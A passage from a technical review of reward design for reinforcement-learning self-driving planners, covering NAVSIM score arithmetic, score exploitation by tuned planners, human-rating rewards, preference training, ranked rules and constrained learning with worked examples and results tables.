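| Rule-based (IDM) | 4.0% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
| SMART | 4.6% | 1.7% | 81.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 2.1% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human drivers | 21.2% | 9.5% | 63.7% |

The policy caused more collisions when driving among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones, perhaps because the aggressive drivers behaved more like its training partners. Its collision rate in replayed traffic is over four times the 4.9 percent that Cornelisse and colleagues measured in their hardest scenarios without human data. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different scenarios and penalties, and Distelzweig and colleagues blame the tested car for every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist.

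The simple-reward policy also drove roughly. On nuPlan's standard test with reactive traffic, a version trained on nuPlan's maps scored 67.2, far below CaRL's 90.6. It scored 91.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, but only 39.2 for comfort and 62.5 for time to collision.

Distelzweig and colleagues tried to make up for the simple reward after training. They let a rule-based planner drive and used the policy only when the planner found no acceptable manoeuvre. In those cases, they simulated the policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and chose the best. In the interactive scenarios, this reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0 to 0.5 percent in rule-based traffic, but only from 21.2 to 14.6 percent in replayed human traffic. They did not test a self-play policy trained with a human imitator.

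## Benchmark scores and human ratings used as rewards

Cornelisse and colleagues used half an hour of human driving to determine behavior that their reward left unspecified. Many planners from 2025 and 2026 rely far more on human driving at the start of training. They learn to plan from camera images by imitating recorded drives, often about 100,000 short scenes. Reinforcement learning then tunes them to raise their score on a public benchmark, in many cases NAVSIM. The designer doesn't have to invent a reward, and the planner trains on the same score that researchers later use to compare it with other planners.

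Sheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreVLA*, follow this sequence. Their network first learns to predict the human driver's path, along with the camera and depth images that come next. In the second stage it proposes several plans for each scene, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares them:

advantage = (score of the plan − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

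Training makes plans with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. Four plans that score 1, 0.9, 0.58 and 0 have advantages of 0.97, 0.72, −0.10 and −1.59. Sheng and colleagues add a bonus for unusual plans that already score well. They identify unusual plans by how unsure the network is about the images that would follow. Their planner reaches 93.7 out of 100 on NAVSIM, where the recorded human drivers score 94.8.

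### The NAVSIM score

*NAVSIM* (2024) tests planners on real sensor data without having to generate new images. The planner sees up to a second and a half of a recording and commits itself to a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller steers the car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The benchmark then calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

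| Subscore | Value |
|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
| DAC, drivable area | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 |
| EP, progress | Share of the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover, from 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | 0 if it ever falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| C, comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits |

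Like CaRL's reward, the formula applies collision penalties by multiplication, so no amount of progress can make up for hitting a pedestrian within the same four seconds. The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from the rule-based planner and from a 2023 nuPlan competition. *NAVSIM* describes them as robust because the top three entries in the 2024 NAVSIM competition keep their places under equal weights. That supports using the weights to rank planners, but a planner trained on the score adapts its driving to what they reward.

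### How much crash risk the score accepts

A car that stands still for all four seconds hits nobody, stays on the road and gives its passengers a smooth ride. It loses only the points for progress and scores 7/12, or 0.58. Suppose that the alternative is to drive on with a probability q of a crash. A crash scores 0 and a clean run with full progress scores 1, so driving on is better when

1 − q > 7/12

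That holds for any q below 5/12, or about 42 percent. In the simulator, a plan always has the same outcome in a given scene, but it is still a risk for the planner, which receives only the sensor data and can't distinguish scenes where the plan works from similar ones where it fails.

The calculation assumes that the car is already stationary, that a crash brings the full penalty, and that a successful run keeps its points for time to collision. If the car gets through but comes too close to someone, it loses those points and scores 7/12, the same as if it had stood still. Taking the risk therefore raises the expected score only when a successful run shows no sign of danger, as when the car passes a van that may or may not hide a pedestrian.

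Most real choices are less extreme than full speed or a standstill. A cautious plan with 80 percent of the possible progress scores 11/12, so a bolder plan with full progress scores higher on average as long as it adds less than 8.3 percentage points to the risk of a crash. A gain of 2.4 percentage points in progress makes up for a 1 percent risk of a crash. At 36 km/h, a car that took that risk in every four-second plan would crash about once every 4 km.

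Hitting a static object only halves the score, so the 42 percent limit rises to as much as 59 percent if the car still gets full credit for progress but fails on time to collision. The benchmark also doesn't count some collisions as the car's fault, such as those that happen while it is stationary. If the rule-based planner finds no safe way to advance by at least 5 metres, the benchmark discards low progress scores, so a car behind an obstacle loses no points by waiting. This removes the blocked-lane problem wherever the planner's assessment of the scene is correct.

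A later version, the extended score, also multiplies by checks on driving direction and traffic lights. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), progress and time to collision each have a weight of 5, while lane keeping and two comfort terms each have a weight of 2. No penalty applies when the human driver broke the same rule in the recording. A stationary car that passes every other check scores 11/16, which lowers the limit to 31 percent.

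### Rewarding progress more, or not at all

*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens without the progress term. Its planner, ZTRS, learns without imitating human driving. It chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 four-second paths. Because the simulator can score every path in every training scene beforehand, training can adjust the probabilities of all the paths at once instead of trying a few. The set still depends on human driving, since it was made by grouping similar paths in the nuPlan recordings.

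They trained the planner on three versions of the extended score. The table gives results out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test.

| Terms in the reward | No at-fault collision | Progress | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 98.6 | 63.3 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 82.4 |
| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 85.3 |

Training on the safety terms alone didn't teach the car to stay parked, though it might have in a longer drive. Adding progress to the reward raised the score by 10.4 points, partly because the test also counts progress. The progress subscore rose by 20.5 points and has 5/16 of the weight, which explains about 6 of the 10.4 points. The collision subscore fell from 98.6 to 97.8. If every failure scores zero, at-fault collisions rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent of scenes while the overall score improved by 13 points.

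Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-Drive*, tried the opposite change and paid extra for progress. Their planner first imitates human drivers, then two smaller networks learn to correct the positions and headings in its plan. In the last stage of training the positions, the reward is

NAVSIM score + λ × EP × (2 − EP)

where the second term applies only if the plan passes every check on collisions, road edges, time to collision and comfort. With λ at 1, the test score rose from 88.74 to 88.84. With λ at 2 it fell to 88.72. Each setting had a single training run, and the confidence intervals that Ma and colleagues give for comparisons between their complete systems are several tenths of a point wide, so a gain of 0.1 may be chance.

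Restricting the bonus to safe plans may not reduce risk, because its effect depends on the alternative. The table gives the highest crash risk at which the bolder plan still has the higher expected reward, under the same assumptions as before.

| Choice | NAVSIM score | Extended score | NAVSIM score plus bonus (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full progress instead of standing still | 42% | 31% | 71% |
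| Full progress instead of 80% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

A stationary car gets no bonus, so the bonus makes setting off more attractive, even when it is dangerous. A car already making good progress has most of the bonus and would lose it in a crash, which slightly strengthens its incentive to drive carefully.

Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting a further point for a collision and another for leaving the road. In theory, this lowers the two limits in the last column to 47 and 4 percent, but it didn't help in the test. The average of these penalties over all scenes was 0.0567 without the change, 0.0575 when it applied to the training of positions and 0.0585 when it applied to headings. One reason may be that the training method compares plans for the same scene. A plan that crashes already ranks last in its group, so an extra penalty only lowers its score further. The remaining crashes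 may also come from errors of perception or prediction, which a different penalty doesn't correct.

### What a rising score leaves out

Training on a score changes the driving in whatever way the formula rewards. If some part of the driving gets worse without affecting any term in the formula, the score stays the same, and if the change also gains the car a little progress, the score rises. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in NAVSIM by measuring the driving separately from the score.

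The original score gives driving direction a weight of zero. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues took plans that followed the route and shifted them sideways into oncoming lanes at the same speed. They matched 42 pairs of shifted and unshifted plans that did equally well on the other terms. In the shifted plans, the car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, but the score differed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

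They then compared published planners before and after tuning. Scores in every column but the last are out of 100. Heading jitter is the total, in radians, of how abruptly the planned path changes its rate of turning.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | Driving direction | Lane keeping | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive 2B | 86.3 → 90.5 | 98.0 → 96.7 | 86.0 → 80.2 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive 8B | 86.9 → 90.3 | 98.0 → 97.4 | 85.7 → 83.2 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
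| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | 98.1 → 96.8 | 86.0 → 84.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | 98.7 → 98.5 | 86.3 → 85.1 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | 94.6 → 96.3 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

Four of the five planners scored higher but kept their lanes less well. The DiffusionDrive comparison uses two released versions, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the change. The drop in Qwen-Drive's score for driving direction is too small to be statistically reliable. The fifth planner, NoRD, improved on every measure in the table. It started from a much lower score, which left more ordinary mistakes to correct, and it can choose only among paths taken from human driving.

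The benchmark doesn't penalize the jitter because it measures comfort after the simulated controller has driven the plan, and the controller smooths out much of the zigzag. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDrive's tuned plans before the controller drove them, 70 to 74 percent of the jitter disappeared, but the average score changed by less than 0.01. The comfort limits are also so loose that only 0.14 percent of all the plans they evaluated failed them. Nearly every plan therefore gets the 2 of 12 points for comfort, however smooth or rough its ride is within those limits.

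### Tests that could expose the flaws

An independent check has to measure something different from the training score or carry out the plans differently. A closed-loop simulator does the second by having the planner replan from wherever its own driving has put the car, so small errors can accumulate. Zhu and colleagues tested planners this way, replanning every half second, and found that changing how the simulator executes the plans could turn a gain from tuning into a loss. A real car has its own controller, so a gain measured with one simulated controller may not carry over to it.

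Their results with another planner, Plan-R1, are more favourable. Reinforcement learning raised its closed-loop nuPlan score by 3.4 points in replayed traffic and 6.7 in reactive traffic. Its planned paths became smoother, though the strongest jolts along the direction of travel grew slightly. But Plan-R1's reward consists largely of the same terms as nuPlan's score, so the score tests the planner's driving under new conditions but doesn't test whether those terms reward good driving.

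The same reservation applies to ZTRS. Li and colleagues tested it in the closed-loop simulator HUGSIM, where it hadn't been trained, and argue that its success there shows it wasn't merely exploiting the training score. It beat GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that learns from human driving, by between 2.7 and 9.1 points out of 100 at every level of difficulty. (The paper gives two overall scores for ZTRS, 28.9 and 32.9, one in the text and the other in the results table.) This is good evidence that ZTRS can still drive well when it has to replan. However, HUGSIM's score again combines collisions, road edges, time to collision and comfort, along with route completion, and has no term for driving direction, so a planner that had learned to use the oncoming lane could do well in both tests.

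### Ratings from people

Instead of choosing terms and weights, a designer can ask people which driving they prefer. Waymo's dataset for end-to-end driving does this with its rater feedback score. People have rated up to three possible paths for each scene, and the score of a new plan depends on how close it comes to them:

score at a given moment = the highest value of (rating × closeness) among the rated paths

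The benchmark checks the planned position 3 and 5 seconds ahead. Closeness is greatest inside a box around the rated position and declines outside it. The human driver's recorded path is only one of the candidates, and recorded drives average 8.13 on this measure.

No one looks at the new plan, so the score is still a formula that a planner can exploit. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identify two weaknesses. The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the car can wander between those times and still be inside the right boxes at each check. Only the best match counts, which means the planner can learn to follow whichever well-rated path is easiest to imitate in the training scenes.

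They changed the training reward and kept the original score for testing. The new reward checks the plan at every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the highest value with a weighted sum over all the rated paths, where a path rated y has a weight proportional to e^(τy). If two paths rated 9 and 8 are so far apart that a plan can match only one, the original rule gives the plan a score of 9 or 8, so matching the lower-rated path reduces the score by 11 percent. With τ at 0.3, the weights are 0.57 and 0.43 and the scores are 5.2 and 3.4, a reduction of 34 percent. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving.

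| Training reward | Best test score |
|---|---|
| Original | 7.990 |
| Checks at every second | 7.965 |
| Weighted sum (τ = 1) | 8.147 |
| Both (τ = 1) | 8.130 |
| Both (τ = 0.3) | 8.211 |

The weighted sum seems to help, while the extra checks make no visible difference. This is weak evidence about the extra checks, because the test evaluates the car only at 3 and 5 seconds and misses any wandering in between. Lu and colleagues don't measure how often planners exploited either weakness. The differences are also small for a test on 100 driving sequences, and they chose the checkpoint with the best test score from each training run, which inflates all the results.

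Lu and colleagues had only 338 rated sequences to train on. In one comparison, all sixteen plans for a scene followed the single manoeuvre the planner predicted, and the training score rose to 8.156 while the test score fell. They call this the signature of reward hacking, but it could equally be ordinary overfitting, in which the planner memorises the answers for scenes it has seen. Their main method draws two plans for each of eight manoeuvres, such as braking, turning or changing lanes. These plans differ enough for the ratings to distinguish between them, and the test score rose from 7.70 before reinforcement learning to 8.21.

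A plan that resembles none of the few rated paths gets a low score, whether it is dangerous or sensible. The score has no separate collision term, so how much it penalizes risky plans depends on whether the raters saw any risky paths and how harshly they marked them.

### Preferred and rejected plans

*DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains on pairs of plans, one preferred and one rejected. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from language model training. People often choose the preferred answer when training language models, but DriveDPO uses a formula to choose the preferred plan.

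The planner picks from 8,192 fixed paths. In its first stage of training it learns to give each path a probability proportional to

(similarity to the human drive)^0.1 × NAVSIM score

A path that hits a pedestrian gets a probability of zero, no matter how closely it follows the human driver. Similarity has only a small effect because its exponent is small, so a path with one tenth the similarity keeps 79 percent of its probability.

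In the second stage the planner draws 1,024 paths for a scene. The preferred path is the one with the highest value in this formula. The rejected path is the one closest to the human drive among those that score below 0.3 on NAVSIM, typically a path that looks human but clips another car or the edge of the road. Training then reduces

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(w) / π₀(w)) − ln(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π(w) and π(l) are the planner's probabilities for the preferred and the rejected path, π₀ is a fixed reference planner, β is 0.1, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the planner gives both paths the same probabilities as the reference does, the loss is 0.69. If it gives the preferred path twice the reference's probability and the rejected path half, the loss falls to 0.63. A stationary car scores 0.58 on NAVSIM, so it is never used as the rejected example.

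| Training | No at-fault collision | On the road | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drives only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| NAVSIM score only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The second row fits the earlier arithmetic. The planner trained on the score alone made the most progress and scored 4.7 points higher than the one trained only to imitate people, despite having about twice as many at-fault collisions. Shang and colleagues describe its driving as aggressive. ZTRS also learned from rules alone and was better at avoiding collisions, scoring 97.8 on that measure, but it used the extended score, a different training method and a different network, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

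The preference pairs improved every safety measure without reducing progress. Choosing near-human failures as the rejected examples also helped, since using the lowest-scoring path instead gave a score of only 89.3. In a closed-loop test in CARLA, a version trained on that benchmark's own data completed 30.6 percent of its routes without a violation and within the time limit, compared with 30.0 percent for an older planner. The test didn't include a version without preference pairs, so their contribution there is unknown. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that their preferences have the same limits as the rules and simulator used to produce them.

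### Inferring a reward from human driving

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded driving and infers a reward that would explain it. A common version assumes that people choose a drive with a probability proportional to e^G, where G is its return. If drivers facing a gap wait nine times as often as they go, the return for waiting must be ln 9, or about 2.2 points, higher. The designer supplies features such as speed, distance and jerk, and the algorithm adjusts their weights until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. Many rewards can explain the same driving, including one that is zero everywhere if the method assumes only that people drive optimally. Each adjustment may also require solving the driving problem again, which accounts for the heavy computation that Abouelazm and colleagues mention in their review. A more basic problem is that recordings with almost no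 crashes give little information about how much worse a crash is than the alternatives people chose.

### What developers have published

Several companies that build cars or driving systems have published rewards in research papers. Researchers at NVIDIA took part in ZTRS, which gives its reward in full. Waymo published the rater feedback score, and *Imitation Is Not Enough* also came from a Waymo team. Wayve's example, *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2019), is much older. In it, a real car learned to follow a lane with a reward based on distance. The work on driving intents and CARE-Drive came from the Chinese carmakers Li Auto and Chery, and *ExploreVLA* came from the supplier Bosch.

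These are all research experiments, and they don't show which rewards, if any, the companies use to train the vehicles they sell or operate, or how heavily those rewards penalize a collision compared with a delay. None of the papers comes from Tesla, so they provide no evidence about its rewards.

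## Putting safety before progress with priorities and constraints

In nearly every reward described so far, enough progress can make up for some risk of a crash. A designer could try to prevent this with an enormous collision penalty, but *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that an agent can hardly learn from one. Its method instead enforces safety limits outside the learned policy. Other researchers leave safety to the learning algorithm but rank it above progress or put a limit on harm.

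### A crash in one drive in a million

Suppose an agent is learning to overtake. A drive without an accident returns between −1 and 1, depending on how well it goes, and a drive with an accident returns −r. Accidents with probability p lower the expected return by about pr. If p is one in a million and r is 100, that is 0.0001 points. If a completed overtake is worth 1 point, the agent can make up for this by completing one more overtake in every 10,000 drives. For the risk of an accident to count as much as an overtake, pr must be about 1, so the penalty must be about 1/p, or a million points.

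Such a penalty makes the return extremely variable. If every drive without an accident returns 0, the variance is

pr² − (pr)² = 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² − 1 ≈ 1,000,000

When the penalty r is 1/p, the variance is about 1/p, and for a fixed p it grows with the square of r. The standard deviation is 1,000 points, while the returns of ordinary drives differ by at most 2 points. To estimate a policy's average return with a standard error of 0.1 points, the algorithm needs (1,000 / 0.1)², or 100 million, drives.

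If the agent learns from batches of 10,000 drives, 99 percent of the batches contain no accident, so the penalty has no effect on them. In the rest, a single accident lowers the average by 100 points and outweighs all the other rewards. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want p, the probability of an accident on a drive, to be about one in a billion, so the agent would complete an average of a billion drives before its first accident. A common way to reduce variance is to subtract an estimate of the expected return, but that estimate is just as hard to obtain here.

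The argument applies to risks that bring the agent some benefit. If an agent can reach its goals just as well without taking risks, a small penalty may be enough. With a collision penalty of only a few points, Gigaflow's cars almost never hit copies of themselves, though only after very long training. Penalties for near misses, like the risk term that Abouelazm and colleagues added, also help, because near misses are much more common than crashes.

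### Learned goals and fixed limits

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues split the driving policy into two parts. The learned part chooses a target speed, a position across the road and, for each nearby vehicle, whether to give way, go first or stay clear of its path. A planner that doesn't learn then looks for the path over the next second that best fits these goals. It considers only paths that stay on the road and keep away from the predicted positions of other vehicles.

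To give way, for example, the car should reach the point where the paths cross at least half a second after the other vehicle. A path that gets the car there only 0.2 seconds after the other vehicle receives a penalty of 0.3. The planner can still choose that path if the rest of it is good enough, but it can't choose one that breaks a safety limit. If the learned part makes an unsafe choice, such as going first through a gap that is too small, the planner doesn't carry it out.

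The limits protect the car only if the predictions are right and the planner can find a permitted path. RSS, which the same researchers published a year later, doesn't rely on such predictions. They demonstrated the 2016 system in a simulated merge where cars from both sides have to cross into each other's lanes. The demonstration used proprietary software and data and didn't compare the system with other methods, so they don't present it as a reproducible experiment.

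### Ranked rules

A planner with hard limits must still act when every path breaks one of them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), by Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, therefore treats no outcome as forbidden. Each rule is a formula that measures how badly a drive breaks it, with 0 for full compliance, and a rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority.

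Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly than B does, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more badly than A does. When the rules form a single ranked list, the highest-ranked rule on which the drives differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines alphabetical order.

In an example with invented numbers, a cyclist falls 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. If the car braked at 4 m/s², it would still hit the cyclist at 4.5 m/s. It could instead squeeze past within its lane or cross the lane line into the oncoming lane, which is empty. The car's rules, from highest to lowest priority, are to avoid injury, keep a clearance of 1.5 metres, and stay in its lane.

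| Manoeuvre | Impact speed | Clearance missing | Time over the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 4.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0 s |
| Squeeze past in the lane | none | 1.0 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line | none | 0 m | 2 s |

The injury rule eliminates braking in the lane, and the clearance rule then eliminates squeezing past, so the car crosses the line. A weighted sum that subtracts 1 point per missing metre of clearance and 1 point per second over the line would make the car squeeze past, because squeezing past loses 1 point and crossing loses 2. With ranked rules, the choice doesn't depend on units or weights.

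The order of the rules matters. If staying in the lane ranks above clearance, the car stays in its lane and passes close to the cyclist. If the designer leaves the two rules unranked, neither manoeuvre is better and the software may choose either. Censi and colleagues tested both orders in planning experiments with a stationary vehicle instead of a cyclist. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked first, but stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle when lane keeping ranked first.

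Their production software had about 15 rules. They estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

### Ranked objectives for a learning agent

A rulebook compares drives whose outcomes are known, but a learning agent can only estimate what will happen after each action. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) gives each learned objective its own reward and its own estimate of future return. At each step, the agent first keeps the actions whose estimated safety is within a set tolerance of the best. From these it keeps the actions that do well enough on traffic rules, then chooses among them by comfort and speed.

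Suppose a car is behind a cyclist and the safety estimates are −0.01 for braking, −0.02 for following and −0.30 for overtaking. With a tolerance of 0.2, the car may brake or follow, and the lower-priority objectives favour following. It may not overtake, however much time that would save.

Li and Czarnecki trained agents at a simulated junction of a major and a minor road. An agent received a safety reward of −1 when it collided, or when its time to collision was below 3 seconds and falling. They tested each agent on 1,000 random episodes.

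| Agent | Collisions | Failures to yield | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a separate safety estimate for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Ranking the objectives worked much better than adding them in a weighted sum, and trying other weights didn't help significantly. But the ranked agents also had fixed rules for speed and for ruling out impossible lane changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking. The last improvement came from estimating the danger from each vehicle separately. At one point in training, the weighted-sum agent seemed to be getting safer, but videos showed it stopping abruptly in the middle of the road and waiting until all the traffic had gone.

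*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same kind of filter among pedestrians, with one network for safety and another for speed. *LexiSafe* (2026) trains an agent on ranked objectives using recorded simulator data. The agent met the limit on its first priority before improving the others, whether collisions ranked above speed violations or below them. The method therefore follows the designer's order even if that order is a bad one.

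### When strict priority stops the car

The main objection to ranking is that a tiny gain in safety outweighs any amount of progress. In the cyclist example, a tolerance of zero would leave braking as the only option, because −0.01 is better than −0.02. If braking stays slightly safer at every later step, the car stops and doesn't move again. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* makes this objection and adds that estimates of future return are noisy, so the apparent gain in safety may not exist.

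Methods that rank objectives by priority usually allow a tolerance when comparing actions. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the agent estimates the whole range of possible returns for each action, instead of only the average. It scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one at many points in that range, from bad outcomes to good ones. If two actions' scores on one objective differ by less than the tolerance for that objective, the next objective decides. In CARLA, this agent had fewer collisions and road exits than agents that learned from a single combined reward.

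A tolerance lets the agent trade safety for progress again, in small amounts that can add up. Li and Czarnecki's guarantee limits the total loss of safety reward to the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 20 points, or 20 times the penalty for a collision. The trained agents stayed far below this limit, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out dangerous driving.

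Another remedy, from Censi and colleagues, is to give a rule against being blocked by an obstacle higher priority than the rules on clearance and lane keeping. A car behind a broken-down lorry would then cross the lane line when the way is clear. The designer still has to decide what counts as blocked, for instance whether a car behind a slow cyclist does.

### A ranking inside a single reward

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, build a ranking into an ordinary reward. They train a planner on NAVSIM and count a plan as safe if it passes the checks on at-fault collisions, road edges and time to collision. The reward is

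unsafe plan: S

safe plan: 2 + 0.5 × S + 0.25 × P

S runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for wider safety margins and later violations, and P is the progress subscore, also from 0 to 1. Unsafe plans therefore score between 0 and 1, and safe plans between 2 and 2.75. An unsafe plan can't outscore a safe one by making more progress, but the planner can still use S to tell which of two unsafe plans was closer to being safe.

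This ranks outcomes, but a planner that can't be sure of the outcome has to choose between gambles. A stationary car with full safety margins scores 2.5. Suppose that driving on scores 2.75 if it succeeds and 0 if it ends in a crash. With a success rate of q, driving on has the higher expected reward when

2.75q > 2.5

That holds for any q above about 91 percent, so the reward still favours driving on at a crash risk of up to 9 percent. This is much stricter than the NAVSIM score, which favours driving on at a risk of up to 42 percent under similar assumptions. To lower the limit to one in a million, Sun and colleagues would have to raise the bonus for a safe plan from 2 to about 250,000 points, which would bring back the variance problem.

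Sun and colleagues train with GRPO, as *ExploreVLA* does, and this may loosen the limit. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if a group contains only these two plans, a success that gains 0.25 points counts as much as a failure that loses 2.5. Training then makes driving on more likely if it succeeds in more than half of the scenes that look alike. Real groups contain more varied plans, so this is only a rough guide.

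Before reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues also train the planner on its own failures. Each failed plan comes with a description of what went wrong and a nearby safe path taken from human driving. The table gives NAVSIM results out of 100.

| Training | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 98.6 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Imitation, then ranked reward | 97.8 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 |
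| Imitation and corrections | 98.7 | 95.9 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Imitation and corrections, then NAVSIM score as reward | 98.2 | 94.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Imitation and corrections, then ranked reward | 98.7 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

After the corrections, the ranked reward produced as much progress as the NAVSIM score and fewer collisions. Without the corrections, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision rose from roughly 1.4 to 2.2 percent, even though the reward scores every safe plan above every unsafe one. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since the planner can gain by taking risks that usually succeed. The differences are small, and the table doesn't show how much the results vary between training runs.

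### A limit on expected harm

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a separate limit. The agent maximises its expected return J, while its expected total harm D has to stay at or below a limit η. A common method combines the two as

J − λ × (D − η)

where λ, the multiplier, is the price of harm in points of reward. The policy changes to increase this quantity. Meanwhile, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

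new λ = λ + step size × (D − η), but never below 0

Suppose the limit is 0.6, the agent currently causes an expected harm of 1.0, λ is 2, and the step size is 0.5. The new multiplier is

2 + 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.6) = 2.2

Overtaking a cyclist might gain 1.05 points of reward but add 0.5 to the expected harm. The penalty for that added harm used to be 1 point, so overtaking was worthwhile. The penalty is now 1.1 points, so the agent does better to wait. If the expected harm later falls to 0.4, the next update lowers λ to 2.1. The designer has to choose an acceptable amount of harm but doesn't have to guess the λ that will achieve it.

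Li and Okhrin used this method for the agent whose reward served as the worked example at the start. They calculate a risk for each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do to that person. The harm is

1 / (1 + e^(4.457 − 0.177Δv − c))

where Δv is the change in that road user's velocity, and c is 0.244 for a side collision and −0.431 for one from the rear. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary cyclist weighing 90 kg with the bicycle, and the side value applies, the harm to the cyclist is 0.07 at 10 m/s and 0.29 at 20 m/s. The harm to the people in the car stays below 0.02.

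The agent has to limit a cost that is the sum of three equally weighted terms: the average risk, the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and the worst possible harm regardless of its probability. Because high costs are rare, training replays dangerous moments more often than ordinary ones. The agent also has a memory of recent observations.

Li and Okhrin tested the agents on 75 recorded Waymo scenes that were not used in training. The table gives the average risk to the car and to others.

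| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Cost limit of 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| Cost limit of 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Cost limit of 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Limit of 0.6 on the car's own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |

The strictest limit reduced the risk to others by 82 percent compared with the reward alone. It also reduced the risk to the car below its level when the agent considered only its own safety. Li and Okhrin attribute this to the way road users affect each other, since driving that is safer for one tends to be safer for the other.

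In one scene, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The agent trained on the reward alone tries to overtake through a narrow gap. The agent with the limit stays behind the cyclist and keeps its highest risk to others at about 0.1.

Setting a limit didn't guarantee that the agent would meet it. In the training runs with a limit of 1.0, only the complete version stayed within it. At a limit of 0.6, the risk to others was 0.165 without the extra replay of dangerous moments and 0.213 without the memory, both higher than the 0.158 of the agent that had the cost subtracted from its reward at a fixed weight. A different weight might have improved that agent, so it's uncertain whether the multiplier is better than a well-chosen penalty.

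### Average harm and rare disasters

A limit on expected harm applies to the average over many drives. An agent meets a limit of 0.6 if every drive has a harm score of 0.6, but also if nine drives score 0 and the tenth scores 6. Li and Okhrin's worst-case term raises the score for severe collisions, but the algorithm still averages that score with those of harmless drives.

One reply is to limit the average cost of the worst drives, for example the worst 1 percent. An agent that is harmless on nine drives out of ten and dangerous on the tenth would have a cost of 6, ten times the limit. But a disaster that happens once in a million drives makes up only one in 10,000 of the worst 1 percent, so it can still barely change the average. A limit on a much smaller share of drives would catch it, but the agent would need millions of drives to estimate the average cost of that share. Shalev-Shwartz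 and colleagues' objection to large penalties also applies here.

Their planner checks each path against its safety limits before the car follows it, so the limits don't depend on averages. This makes them a stronger safeguard against rare events that the planner can predict, but they don't help when the sensors miss a pedestrian.

### Choosing the measure of harm

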